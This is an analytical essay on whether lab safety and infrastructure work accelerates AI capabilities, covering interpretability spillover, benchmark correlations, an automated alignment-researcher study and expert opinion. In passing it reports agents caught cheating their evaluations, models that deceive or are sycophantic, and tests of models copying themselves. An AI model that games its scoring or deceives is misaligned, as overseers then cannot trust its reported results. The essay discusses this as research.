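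A third worry was that labs would compete for the best score. The commenter suggested publishing only the highest result on each task, without naming the model. Someone on the evaluation team replied that they had published only how many agents completed each task, which also made models harder to compare. Labs did compete over SWE-bench Verified scores, down to tenths of a point, so the worry was justified. Glaese's remark that this test taught OpenAI a lot also casts some doubt on Christiano's view that insiders learn little from published tests. Christiano's conclusion could still hold, because he allowed for benefits several times larger than the downsides.

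### Garcon and tools for looking inside models

Anthropic's interpretability team described one of its early tools, Garcon, in December 2021. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so a researcher can't simply load it and inspect it. Garcon starts a server that spreads the model over many chips. The researcher can then attach probes to chosen points in the network without knowing which chip holds which part. Each probe can record the activity at its point or change it while the model is running.

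An engineer on a pretraining team might also find Garcon useful, for instance to locate the layer where a failing model's numbers become too large. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Anthropic has used it this way. Like the interpretability team's later inference software, it was probably too specialised for product teams. Garcon may have influenced capabilities more through the discoveries that tools like it made possible.

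### Induction heads and the design of H3 and Hyena

Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, use a mechanism called attention to draw on information from earlier parts of a text. In 2022, Anthropic researchers published a study of attention patterns they called induction heads. If "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text and "Mrs" later appears again, an induction head locates the first "Mrs" and makes the word that followed it, "Dursley", the likely next word. The researchers argued that much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt comes from this kind of copying.

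Nine months later, a paper on a new design called H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos", cited the study. H3 replaces most or all of the attention in a language model with a state space model, which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary. This makes it faster on long texts, because its computation grows with n log n, where n is the length of the text, while the computation for attention grows with n². Doubling the length quadruples the work for attention but slightly more than doubles it for H3. The paper on Hyena, an early 2023 design that built on H3, also credited the work on induction heads. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on LessWrong, called H3 a real example of a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical.

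Anthropic's research on induction heads gave the H3 researchers real but fairly limited help. Earlier state space models were worse at language than transformers. To find out why, the researchers used two toy problems, one of them modelled on induction heads, and found that the older models were poor at recalling earlier words and comparing them with later ones. They then added parts that could do both. Anthropic's research gave them a way to identify the weakness, but they still had to work out how to fix it. Their other toy problem, recalling the partner of an item seen earlier, tests a similar skill and is several years older than the Anthropic study, so they might well have found the same weakness without that study, a little later.

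Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that other papers had also credited interpretability this way. To his knowledge, however, none of the resulting ideas had contributed to the best models or kept their advantage as models grew. He added that this was weak evidence about the future, because a single lasting idea could have a very large effect.

That was in 2023, and the effect since then is less clear. A later design called Mamba adapted part of H3, and companies such as AI21 Labs and Nvidia have released large models that combine Mamba layers with attention. These models are good but not the most capable. Designs derived from H3 are therefore used in products, but there is no public evidence that the leading models use them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their models. In any case, each later design draws less on the original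 work on induction heads.

Research on attention offers a stronger case for spillover. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts argues that sustained study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements. He mentions work on attention sinks, which are positions in a text that attract a lot of attention without being important. He also says that much of this was informal analysis guided by intuition, unlike the structured methods prominent in interpretability. Engineers who want better models do this kind of analysis themselves, so a safety team's contribution to it may be easy to replace.

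### Whether to publish interpretability research

Chan and Marius Hobbhahn had already discussed the problem in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the procedures a network has learned, as one might reconstruct a program from its machine code. They concluded that whether to publish a finding depends on how much it helps alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended that researchers first show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely.

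Many commenters thought even this was too cautious. One wrote that very few people work on interpretability and a great many work on capabilities, so publishing helps the small field far more. Another quoted a comparison with cars and guns, which improved through thousands of small changes by people who used them. Interpretability software could improve in the same way if everybody had it. On this view, getting AI six months sooner would be worth it if developers could then easily look inside their models and routinely did so.

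An academic at the University of Melbourne said that his colleagues would publish something anyway, and that he would rather they published interpretability research than another paper on making models better. This argument works for universities but is weaker for a safety engineer at a lab, who might otherwise do alignment work that is less useful to capabilities teams.

The case against publishing starts from the idea that understanding a network helps people both control it and improve it. One commenter imagined a tool that explained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, so well that a programmer could hand-code its procedure for choosing moves. Such a tool would be a huge advance for alignment, and probably for capabilities too. The commenter thought interpretability looked harmless in 2023 only because it didn't yet work very well. If so, the record of H3 and Hyena is weak evidence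 of what better tools would do.

In the discussion of H3, a critic added that capabilities are easier to improve than alignment and have more people working on them, so any new finding will help capabilities more. The critic suggested studying something narrower, such as how a model represents values. Someone else pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow. If capabilities researchers already have ten ways to improve a model, an eleventh may be worth little to them, while alignment researchers with no good method could gain a great deal from their first.

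In the replies to Hobbhahn and Chan, the participants also disagreed about how freely a lab's interpretability team can choose its research. One guessed that Anthropic's team was under a lot of pressure to help with capabilities. Another doubted that managers set such goals and thought the team largely chose its own work. The first then described a milder pressure: people want to impress their colleagues, and colleagues at an AI company get excited about better models. Neither claimed inside knowledge. Anthropic's later job adverts describe a joint project between the interpretability and pretraining teams, which confirms that the two groups work together but not that anyone was pushed into it.

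Hobbhahn and Chan's recommendation lets researchers publish a finding later if they first keep it private, which is useful because publication can't be undone. But it is hard to apply, because somebody has to recognise a finding's capabilities potential before publication. Few people reading about induction heads in early 2022 would have guessed that they would help researchers design a competitor to the transformer. The recommendation also doesn't reduce spillover inside a lab.

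## Measuring whether safety work also raises general capability

To follow Hobbhahn and Chan's advice, researchers have to guess how much a finding will help capabilities, but for some kinds of work they can measure the effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that safety researchers test each new method for safety and general capability and report the two results together.

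### Reporting both gains

A researcher can raise a model's score on a safety test without changing its general ability, or by making the model more capable overall. The extra general ability is the capabilities externality. One example is truthfulness, which improves if a model gets more facts right, judges its own uncertainty better or lies less. Ordinary AI research already aims to get more facts right, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on uncertainty and honesty. They are also wary of training models on people's preferences about everyday tasks, as RLHF does, because people prefer smarter models.

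In one example, researchers compared how well image models flagged unusual inputs, a task called anomaly detection, with how accurately the same models recognised ordinary pictures. More accurate models were generally better at anomaly detection, but researchers could also improve it without making a model much more accurate.

The paper recommends improving the "safety-capabilities ratio" but gives no formula for it. If the ratio is safety gain divided by capability gain, it can favor a method that improves safety less. A method that adds 10 points of safety and 2 of capability scores 5, while one that adds 1 point of safety and 0.1 of capability scores 10. A high ratio also doesn't guarantee a net benefit. In the modest case, the sampling service has a ratio of about 12, yet its benefit and harm roughly cancel out.

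Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest a more cautious rule of not raising general capabilities at all. Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study later risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require such models, and that the rest of the field will supply them anyway. Under this rule, the alignment engineer would have to wait for a product team to build a fast sampling service. The wait could set her team's work back a lot if it lasted a year, though a month would make little difference.

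### A questionnaire and a faster sampler

The paper includes a 15-item questionnaire for researchers about their own work. The first eight items cover the work's effect on the safety of future AI, the next six cover its effect on capabilities, and the last is for other comments. In one item, researchers describe a way their work could speed up capabilities. In another, they tick a box if the work helps research towards any of a long list of general goals, including efficiency and scalability.

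Hendrycks and Mazeika completed the questionnaire for five papers. One was about Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether an AI agent behaves morally. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, the Jiminy Cricket researchers modified Hugging Face Transformers, a popular open-source library, so that it sampled from GPT-2 more efficiently. This is almost exactly what the alignment engineer does. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged on the questionnaire that the change "contributes to general capabilities research", but left the box for general goals empty. They explained that the change was a minor part of the project and that other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

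The first reason is weak, since a minor part of a project can have the largest effect if many people reuse it. The second is better, because if equally fast tools already existed, the counterfactual lead was close to zero. But the sheet omits how much faster sampling became and whether anyone else used the new code, so readers can't check the answer.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also co-wrote the Jiminy Cricket paper, so they were grading their own work. Anyone who completes the form for their own paper has a similar reason to leave boxes empty. A lab could reduce this problem by asking someone on a capabilities team to answer the capabilities questions, since that person knows which tools the team would adopt.

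### One capability score for many models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks and Mazeika also co-authored, used test results instead of researchers' own judgement to look for safety benchmarks that mostly measure general ability. A company can train a larger model, see its score on such a benchmark rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

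The researchers first made a table with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's 12 results into one number:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is how many standard deviations the model is above or below the average on the first benchmark, and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models' scores out as much as possible. A single score works well because models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the others. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not been trained to chat. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

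Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the chat models by capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, where higher meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68. The researchers counted anything below 0.4 as low.

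| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising very capable AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
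| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. Some correlations were strongly negative because more capable models knew more about cyberattacks and were more sycophantic. A company can't improve those results just by training a larger model.

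The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. But the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts for which lower is better, also depends on accuracy, so the first model gets 0.09 and the second 0.24. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

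Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities. They also complain that research on "scalable oversight", which is meant to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, has come to mean rewarding individual reasoning steps and improving mathematical performance. OpenAI's work on process supervision fits that description.

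### Later tests

Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen1.5, so the sample has fewer than 26 independent cases. None of the 26 came from OpenAI or Anthropic. A correlation among these models might not hold for newer ones with different safety training.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents and found that correlations can change substantially depending on which models are included. The correlation between capability and misalignment results was −0.45 across the original 21 models and −0.16 after 19 more were added, though the margin of error for the second figure included the first. Among models from the same organisation, the correlations between capability and safety averaged close to zero. Models from different organisations often had similar capability but different safety results, as one would expect if each company's safety training matters.

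*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity and copying themselves. Its safety results correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. This supports what Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested, that tests of how a model tends to behave correlate less with capability than tests of what it knows.

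*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data and code to compare nine safety benchmarks on which a company can't improve its score just by training a more capable model. Except for three jailbreak tests, most had little correlation with one another. A model that resists jailbreaks may therefore still be sycophantic or badly calibrated. This is a problem for a safety-capabilities ratio, because safety can't be reduced to a single number as well as general ability can.

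### Why infrastructure is missing from the data

A high correlation between capability and safety scores shows that more capable models do better on the safety test, but not how they became more capable or whether a safety team helped. It also doesn't show that improving the safety score requires more capability. TruthfulQA scores rise with capability across models, but an engineer might find a way to make one model repeat fewer misconceptions without improving anything else. To find out, she would have to test the same model before and after the change, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

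Neither method can detect the effect of the sampling service, because the service doesn't change the model. GPT-2 gets the same scores whether it answers in one second or two. If faster sampling lets a company finish training a model in 80 days instead of 90, the model gets the same scores ten days earlier. Ren and colleagues also compared safety scores with the computation used for training, but this misses the gain too. Where they had no published figure, they estimated computation by multiplying a model's number of parameters by the amount of training text and by six, so a run that takes half as long on the same chips gets the same estimate.

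A lab could measure part of the effect by giving the service to half of its capabilities teams for a month and counting how many experiments each half completed. The comparison would show how much the service speeds up research, but not how much sooner the next model arrives.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

In a recent experiment from Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured safety and capability together and also produced a piece of shared infrastructure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes the system they built, in which AI agents look for training methods that make models behave better. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks.

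For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open-weight model for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote the code. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and posted the result on a forum that the other agents could read. The system scored each benchmark by how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

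share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any one score doesn't improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by raising only the easiest one.

The system also tested each trained model on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at one of them. This rule catches safety methods that reduce capability, but it would pass a method that makes a model both safer and better at mathematics. The main text doesn't report whether any of the winning methods did this, so the experiment doesn't measure capabilities externalities the way Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted.

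For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas in total for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

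Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. A fairer test would have given both sides the same number of attempts. Still, the agents cost much less, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a person.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If alignment training delays a release, this kind of automation could shorten that delay, even if no capabilities team used the system.

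### Which parts would help any research

The behavioural audits and the benchmarks for the ten failures are specific to safety. Most of the rest would be useful in other research: the agents that survey the literature, the forum and leaderboard, the files in which agents record what they have tried, and the evaluator that hides test data from the agents. If an engineer replaced the sycophancy benchmarks with harder mathematics problems, the same system could look for ways to make models better at mathematics. The main text doesn't report such a test or say whether capabilities teams at Anthropic use the system. Chen and colleagues have published the code, so other labs can try it.

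The general parts also seem to account for much of the system's success. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in the sycophancy experiment, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. In another comparison, removing the literature survey lowered the share from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

Capabilities teams probably gain little time from this system. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's AI research, so those teams very likely had similar tools. Even the monitor, which caught agents cheating in 2.4% of their attempts, would be useful in capabilities research, where cheating also wastes chips and produces false results.

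Systems like this may still help capabilities research more than safety research over time, because they need a score to optimize. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to check, so automated researchers could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing failures that already had public benchmarks. They expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, which makes experiments slow and expensive. They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

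## What experts and lab engineers say about the trade-off

Tests on models miss most of the effects of infrastructure, so judging those effects depends partly on informed opinion. For *Anonymous advice* (2022), 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether somebody who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. It chose people it considered especially well informed and knew to have a range of views. Eleven replied, and their answers were published in full, numbered but without names. None of them discussed a safety team's software spreading to other teams, but much of their reasoning applies to it.

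### How much one person adds

Expert 10 thought that people concerned about AI risk generally worry too much about speeding up capabilities, because one engineer or researcher usually has little effect. Better safety research at the company, or the skills and contacts the engineer gains, can easily outweigh that effect. Expert 8 tried to estimate how much one person matters. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds about 1/6,000 to the field. If everyone contributed equally, a year of that person's work would bring AI forward by about an hour and a half.

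Expert 9 believed that contributions are very unequal, with top researchers and engineers single-handedly accounting for large amounts of progress. On Expert 8's figures, an engineer worth a hundred average ones would bring AI forward by about six days a year. Expert 9 attributed the difference to talent, but for a shared tool, much of the difference comes from how many colleagues are waiting on the step it speeds up. The same sampling service was worth one day in the modest case and 64 days in the extreme one.

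Expert 1 wanted labs to slow down, but still thought that what a junior employee learns there probably does more good than their work does harm. The expert made an exception for jobs that have a lot of influence on capabilities but teach few skills useful for safety, such as raising money for a lab or publicising its results. An engineer who runs a service for hundreds of colleagues also has a lot of influence, even if she is fairly junior, but unlike a fundraiser, she could later use her skills in a safety organisation.

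Expert 4 saw considerations of similar weight on both sides and advised against being confident in any answer. If powerful AI comes sooner, there is less time for alignment research, but fewer companies may be in the race when it matters most.

### Why four experts advised against it

Experts 3, 5, 7 and 9 opposed capabilities work by default. Expert 3 feared that humanity would destroy itself if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, well before it knew how to direct it. Some alignment problems take years however many people work on them. Expert 3 imagined one that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and supposed that the world survives for five years after AGI arrives. Researchers could solve half of the problem in those five years, but they would need ten years before AGI to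 solve the other half. If AGI arrived after nine years, 5% of the problem would still be unsolved when the five years ended.

In this example, a year of research with AGI is worth two years without it. Christiano guessed the same ratio for later and earlier days, but he expected some of the lost time to be regained later. Expert 3's five years stay the same length no matter how soon AGI arrives, so none of the lost time is regained.

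Expert 3 accepted that alignment work sometimes advances capabilities, and could tolerate this if a team kept its results strictly private, understood the danger and could hold back an unsafe system. The sampling service meets the first condition as long as nobody publishes it. The other two depend mostly on the company's leaders, and a single engineer has little power over them. Expert 3 also expected most teams that promise secrecy to start keeping it too late, after they had published enough for others to follow.

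Expert 5 objected above all to publishing advances, releasing code and showing off results that draw more people into the field. Expert 5 wrote, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." By that standard, releasing the sampling service as open-source software is much worse than sharing it with another team at the same lab. But Expert 5 also told readers to choose companies that don't advance frontier capabilities, which rules out frontier labs even if they publish nothing.

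Expert 9 argued that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities helps twice, by speeding up alignment and by not speeding up AI. An engineer whose tool speeds up both provides only part of that benefit. Still, Expert 9 thought that much of the most promising alignment work has implications for capabilities, and that safety teams at companies often criticised for their capabilities work are probably helpful. Expert 7 advised people to be sceptical unless the research has a big payoff of another kind.

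### Work that eases a bottleneck

Expert 6 said the label "capabilities" is little help in judging whether a project is good or bad. Expert 6 worried most about "AGI-bottleneck" work, which makes it more efficient to train large models that understand the world, for example through better optimisers, lower-precision arithmetic or better hardware. Much training infrastructure fits this description, and so does the sampling service wherever reinforcement learning has to wait for a model's answers. The application that OpenAI's safety staff use to label data doesn't fit it.

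Expert 6 was less concerned about work that duplicates what others are doing, or that is hard to build on because it is tied to today's hardware, software or models. Internal infrastructure often fits both descriptions, because engineers write it for one company's cluster and replace it when the cluster changes, and rival labs are solving much the same problems.

Expert 6 advised people to avoid bottleneck work, even if it would be good for their careers, unless it clearly helps alignment or they take careful steps to limit the harm. Expert 6 also advised anyone whose alignment project would ease a bottleneck to talk it over with others first, but expected most of these conversations to end with a decision to go ahead, because a project that isn't trying to speed up AI matters very little next to the many that are. This argument is weaker for a shared tool, because hundreds of people who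 are trying to speed up AI may use it.

Expert 2 thought avoiding such mixed work altogether would be a mistake, because a complete solution to alignment has to include some areas closely tied to capabilities. One example is amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them supervise more capable ones. Expert 8 went further and considered the line between safety and capabilities too blurred to guide most career decisions. Expert 8 also warned that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it leads a company to deploy a model it would otherwise have thought too risky. That can happen when engineers finish safeguards sooner, even if no capabilities team uses their code.

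Expert 11 thought the main thing people can influence is whether the leading labs trust one another enough to agree on rules and enforce them. In Expert 11's view, a capabilities job is worth taking if the employee can honestly reduce one lab's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it by about one percentage point, but a tenth of a point might be too little. Expert 11 added that someone with an insight that would bring AGI six months closer can choose not to tell their employer. This would be awkward for an infrastructure engineer, because a tool she keeps to herself doesn't help the alignment team either.

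### What 11 replies can show

The survey doesn't measure how common each view is among experts. Four of the 11 who replied (36%) opposed capabilities work by default, but 80,000 Hours deliberately invited people who disagreed, so the share on each side partly reflects its choice of whom to ask. Another 11 people were invited but didn't reply. If none of them agreed with those four, the share among all 22 would be 18%, and if all of them did, it would be 68%. 80,000 Hours thinks the replies probably represent the range of views well, which is plausible.

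Anonymity probably made the answers franker, but readers can't tell which of the 11 experts worked at a lab, owned shares in one or had maintained a system that other teams used. The survey is more useful as a collection of arguments than as evidence about the size of the spillover. Expert 8 came closest to a calculation by dividing by 6,000, which assumes that everyone counts equally.

### Three people who chose lab jobs

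Bilal Chughtai wrote *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* shortly before he joined a lab's safety team. One attraction was access to the lab's models, chips and infrastructure, which he thought greatly help many kinds of safety research. Another was being close to the people who build the model. An outside researcher has to hope that somebody at the lab reads a paper, believes it and acts on it, whereas a researcher at the lab has a manager whose job includes making the case to colleagues.

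A commenter thought people overrate the first advantage. The commenter wrote that lab infrastructure allows bigger experiments but makes small ones no easier, and that in-house systems make the work more frustrating. If that's right, a safety engineer's best chance to help is with large experiments. Those also most resemble capabilities research, so the tools she builds for them are the most likely to spread to capabilities teams.

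One of Chughtai's reasons against joining a lab was that each may be bringing a dangerous technology closer, and he thought it reasonable to feel bad about working at one even in a safety role. He was describing the company as a whole and did not estimate how much his own work would contribute. He also doubted that one person can change a lab's priorities. In spring 2024, many safety-focused employees, some very senior, left OpenAI after losing confidence that its leaders would put enough weight on safety. Chughtai also thought that outside groups had started most of the promising lines of safety research and that labs had taken them up later.

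Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he would help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. His job had little to do with infrastructure, but he discussed acceleration more openly than most new employees do in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

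Carlsmith nevertheless thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He counted its contributions to the race and to faster progress as real harms, but weighed them against what a frontier company is unusually well placed to do, such as sharing alignment research on its best models, providing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He was less sure of this than he would have liked, and he acknowledged that the comparison might be misleading, partly because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company didn't exist.

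In a footnote, he wrote that parts of the AI safety community had been "overly purist" about safety work that might speed up capabilities, though he saw arguments on both sides. In another, he agreed that Anthropic's researchers had played a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities, and cited Amodei's work on early GPT models. He thought acceleration was one downside among several and that some people had treated it as decisive.

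Carlsmith did not think the choice to work at Anthropic depended on whether the company does good overall. He said that employees, roughly speaking, strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, so working at a harmful one is usually harmful. But he thought particular jobs could be exceptions, and that several people doing safety work at companies more harmful than Anthropic were right to be there. The exception applies more easily to engineers who build specialised tools than to those who build general ones. Software for editing a model's internal activity mostly helps interpretability research, whereas a sampling service that every team uses helps nearly everything the company does. The engineer who builds the sampling service therefore has more reason to care whether the company as a whole does good.

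One reader thought Carlsmith's post made a complete case against joining Anthropic but reached the opposite conclusion, and that he should campaign for an international treaty instead. Another person replied that Carlsmith just weighed the same arguments differently. Carlsmith supported global restraint on building superintelligence, and thought a lab employee could help achieve it by giving the public credible evidence of danger.

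Adam Jones is much closer to the engineer in the example. (He is not Andy Jones, who wrote Anthropic's 2021 recruiting post.) In his online profile, he says he works on reinforcement learning infrastructure at Anthropic and is interested in using this kind of training to make models better at alignment research and pandemic defence. He previously ran AI safety training programmes and advised the British government on AI policy.

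Jones's reasons concern what the models will learn to do, not whether other teams can use the infrastructure. But a system that can train a model to do alignment research can probably also train it to do other machine-learning research, since both involve writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. The pandemic work is easier to separate because it needs its own tasks and scoring rules, even if it shares the underlying software. The profile doesn't estimate spillover, but it is too short for us to infer that Jones hasn't considered it. His case shows that someone with a background in AI safety can choose a job at the centre of model training because of the risks.

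### Ellen's case against safety research at labs

Remmelt Ellen thinks technical safety researchers are making a mistake, and gave four reasons in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). First, safety researchers can't catch up, because other engineers keep making the models larger and connecting them to more systems, in combinations that nobody can check. Second, techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas. Third, commercial pressure changes what labs do, and managers can move people to work they never signed up for. Fourth, visible safety research helps labs recruit idealistic staff, win over politicians and sell to customers.

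Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the first and third reasons make the jobs less valuable but can't by themselves make them harmful. He said the second and fourth could, but that this would mean it would be better if labs spent less on safety, and he wanted very solid arguments before he believed that.

In reply, Ellen distinguished how safe a system is from how safe it looks. Ellen argued that if nobody can make ever-larger general models safe, research adds almost nothing to actual safety but still reassures the investors, customers and regulators who could otherwise force labs to stop. Ellen accepted Cotton-Barratt's summary of this as the central argument.

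So Ellen's view doesn't depend on the spillover being large. In the modest case for the sampling service, the benefit to safety and the harm roughly cancelled out. If lab safety research achieves almost nothing, the benefit shrinks towards zero and the harm remains. Anyone who rejects Ellen's first reason has to go back to weighing the benefit against the harm.

Cotton-Barratt did reject it. He thought that methods for controlling AI systems only need to work long enough to get important safety work out of those systems. He also doubted that investors or regulators can tell a good safety team from a mediocre one, so better work might not do much for a lab's image. Ellen called this "a fair argument" and said he would think about it. The point about image applies especially to infrastructure, since few politicians will ever hear of the service that runs a lab's experiments. The engineer may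 still improve the lab's image if the experiments lead to research that the lab publicises.

Another commenter, Derek Shiller, thought even a mostly ceremonial safety job could be worth having. He argued that capabilities researchers would probably take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with somebody who worried about the risks. An infrastructure engineer whom other teams depend on has many chances to raise her concerns while sharing her tools. But colleagues who are mainly grateful for faster experiments may not ask what she thinks about alignment.

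Shiller added that employees can report reckless behaviour that outsiders never see. This was the crux for Ellen, who thought having researchers in labs might be good overall if some of them actually blew the whistle on bad engineering practices. In early 2024 he knew of none who had. Chughtai later mentioned an OpenAI whistleblower who had testified to a US Senate committee on AI safety.

On the LessWrong copy of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a commenter argued that if a worried person turns down a lab job, somebody less worried will do it almost as well, so even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking. Somebody else had asked Ellen why it would be worse for a member of the effective altruism movement to fill such a job than for an outsider. Ellen answered that looking only at individual decisions can be limiting. If organisations such as 80,000 Hours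 stopped recommending lab jobs, he argued, a whole community would see that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain, and people could start acting together to restrict the labs' work. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation disagreed with Ellen and thought some readers should even take non-safety jobs at labs.

### Mowshowitz's narrower test

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disagreed with 80,000 Hours about those non-safety jobs but accepted part of its view. On its podcast, he said that joining a lab is reasonable for someone who has checked that the lab does real safety work, will be doing that work, and can expect that it "will not effectively end up as capabilities work". He firmly rejected building frontier AI to gain experience or influence, and said that people can learn to work with AI in many places that don't push the frontier.

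Mowshowitz judges work by where it ends up, whatever the engineer intended. On a strict reading, the sampling service would fail his test as soon as a capabilities team adopted it. On a more generous reading, some reuse would be acceptable if the service mainly supported safety research. It's unclear from his remarks which reading he meant.

In a forum discussion of the interview, one participant thought people should ask how much work advances capabilities relative to safety, rather than whether it advances them at all. Honest models are more useful to customers, for example, but it would be silly for nobody to work on detecting deception. The participant struggled to think of any useful safety work that didn't help capabilities somewhat. When someone suggested hiding results from the labs, the participant replied that safety research matters only if labs use it. The strict version of Mowshowitz's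 test would rule out nearly all lab infrastructure and nearly all useful safety research.

Mowshowitz also guessed that only hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, people directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways. That would make each of them more important than Expert 8's figure of 6,000 implies. If 1,000 people contributed equally, one more person would bring AI forward by almost nine hours a year, which is less than the modest estimate for a single shared tool.

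### A letter from lab employees

In July 2026, more than 1,100 lab employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Many lab employees therefore share outside critics' concern about the speed of AI development but continue to work at the labs.

Signing the letter doesn't show what an employee thinks about the effect of their own work. One engineer might sign because she thinks her tools affect the pace of AI development and wants every company to slow down, so that she can slow down without giving rivals an advantage. Another might sign because he thinks his tools don't affect the pace and only an agreement between companies could. The number of signatures also doesn't show how many staff disagreed, never saw the letter or were afraid to sign it.

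### Money, colleagues and who joins

Lab employees have financial reasons to think well of their work. Chughtai warned that staff are "extremely financially correlated" with the company's success, especially at Anthropic and OpenAI, where they could rarely sell their shares, unlike staff at Google DeepMind or Meta. Receiving shares in stages also gives employees a reason to stay longer. This conflict of interest is strongest for people who help decide whether to release a model. An infrastructure engineer has less say in that decision, but still gains if the company sells more because of her work.

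Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, though he recognised that this left some risk of distorted incentives. He told a reader that he would accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion believed that shares hardly affected their judgement, and was more worried about the influence of friends, a stable, high-status job and not wanting to hurt people's feelings. Another reader pointed out that failing to notice an influence is poor evidence that it isn't there.

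Several people worried more about the influence of colleagues than about the influence of money. In Expert 1's experience, staff at capabilities labs tend to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, partly because they want it to be and partly because the people around them think so. Expert 4 feared that someone could come to think AI risk is exaggerated without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Chughtai expected new employees to drift towards the typical view among their colleagues, but acknowledged that this view might be more accurate than the one they arrived with.

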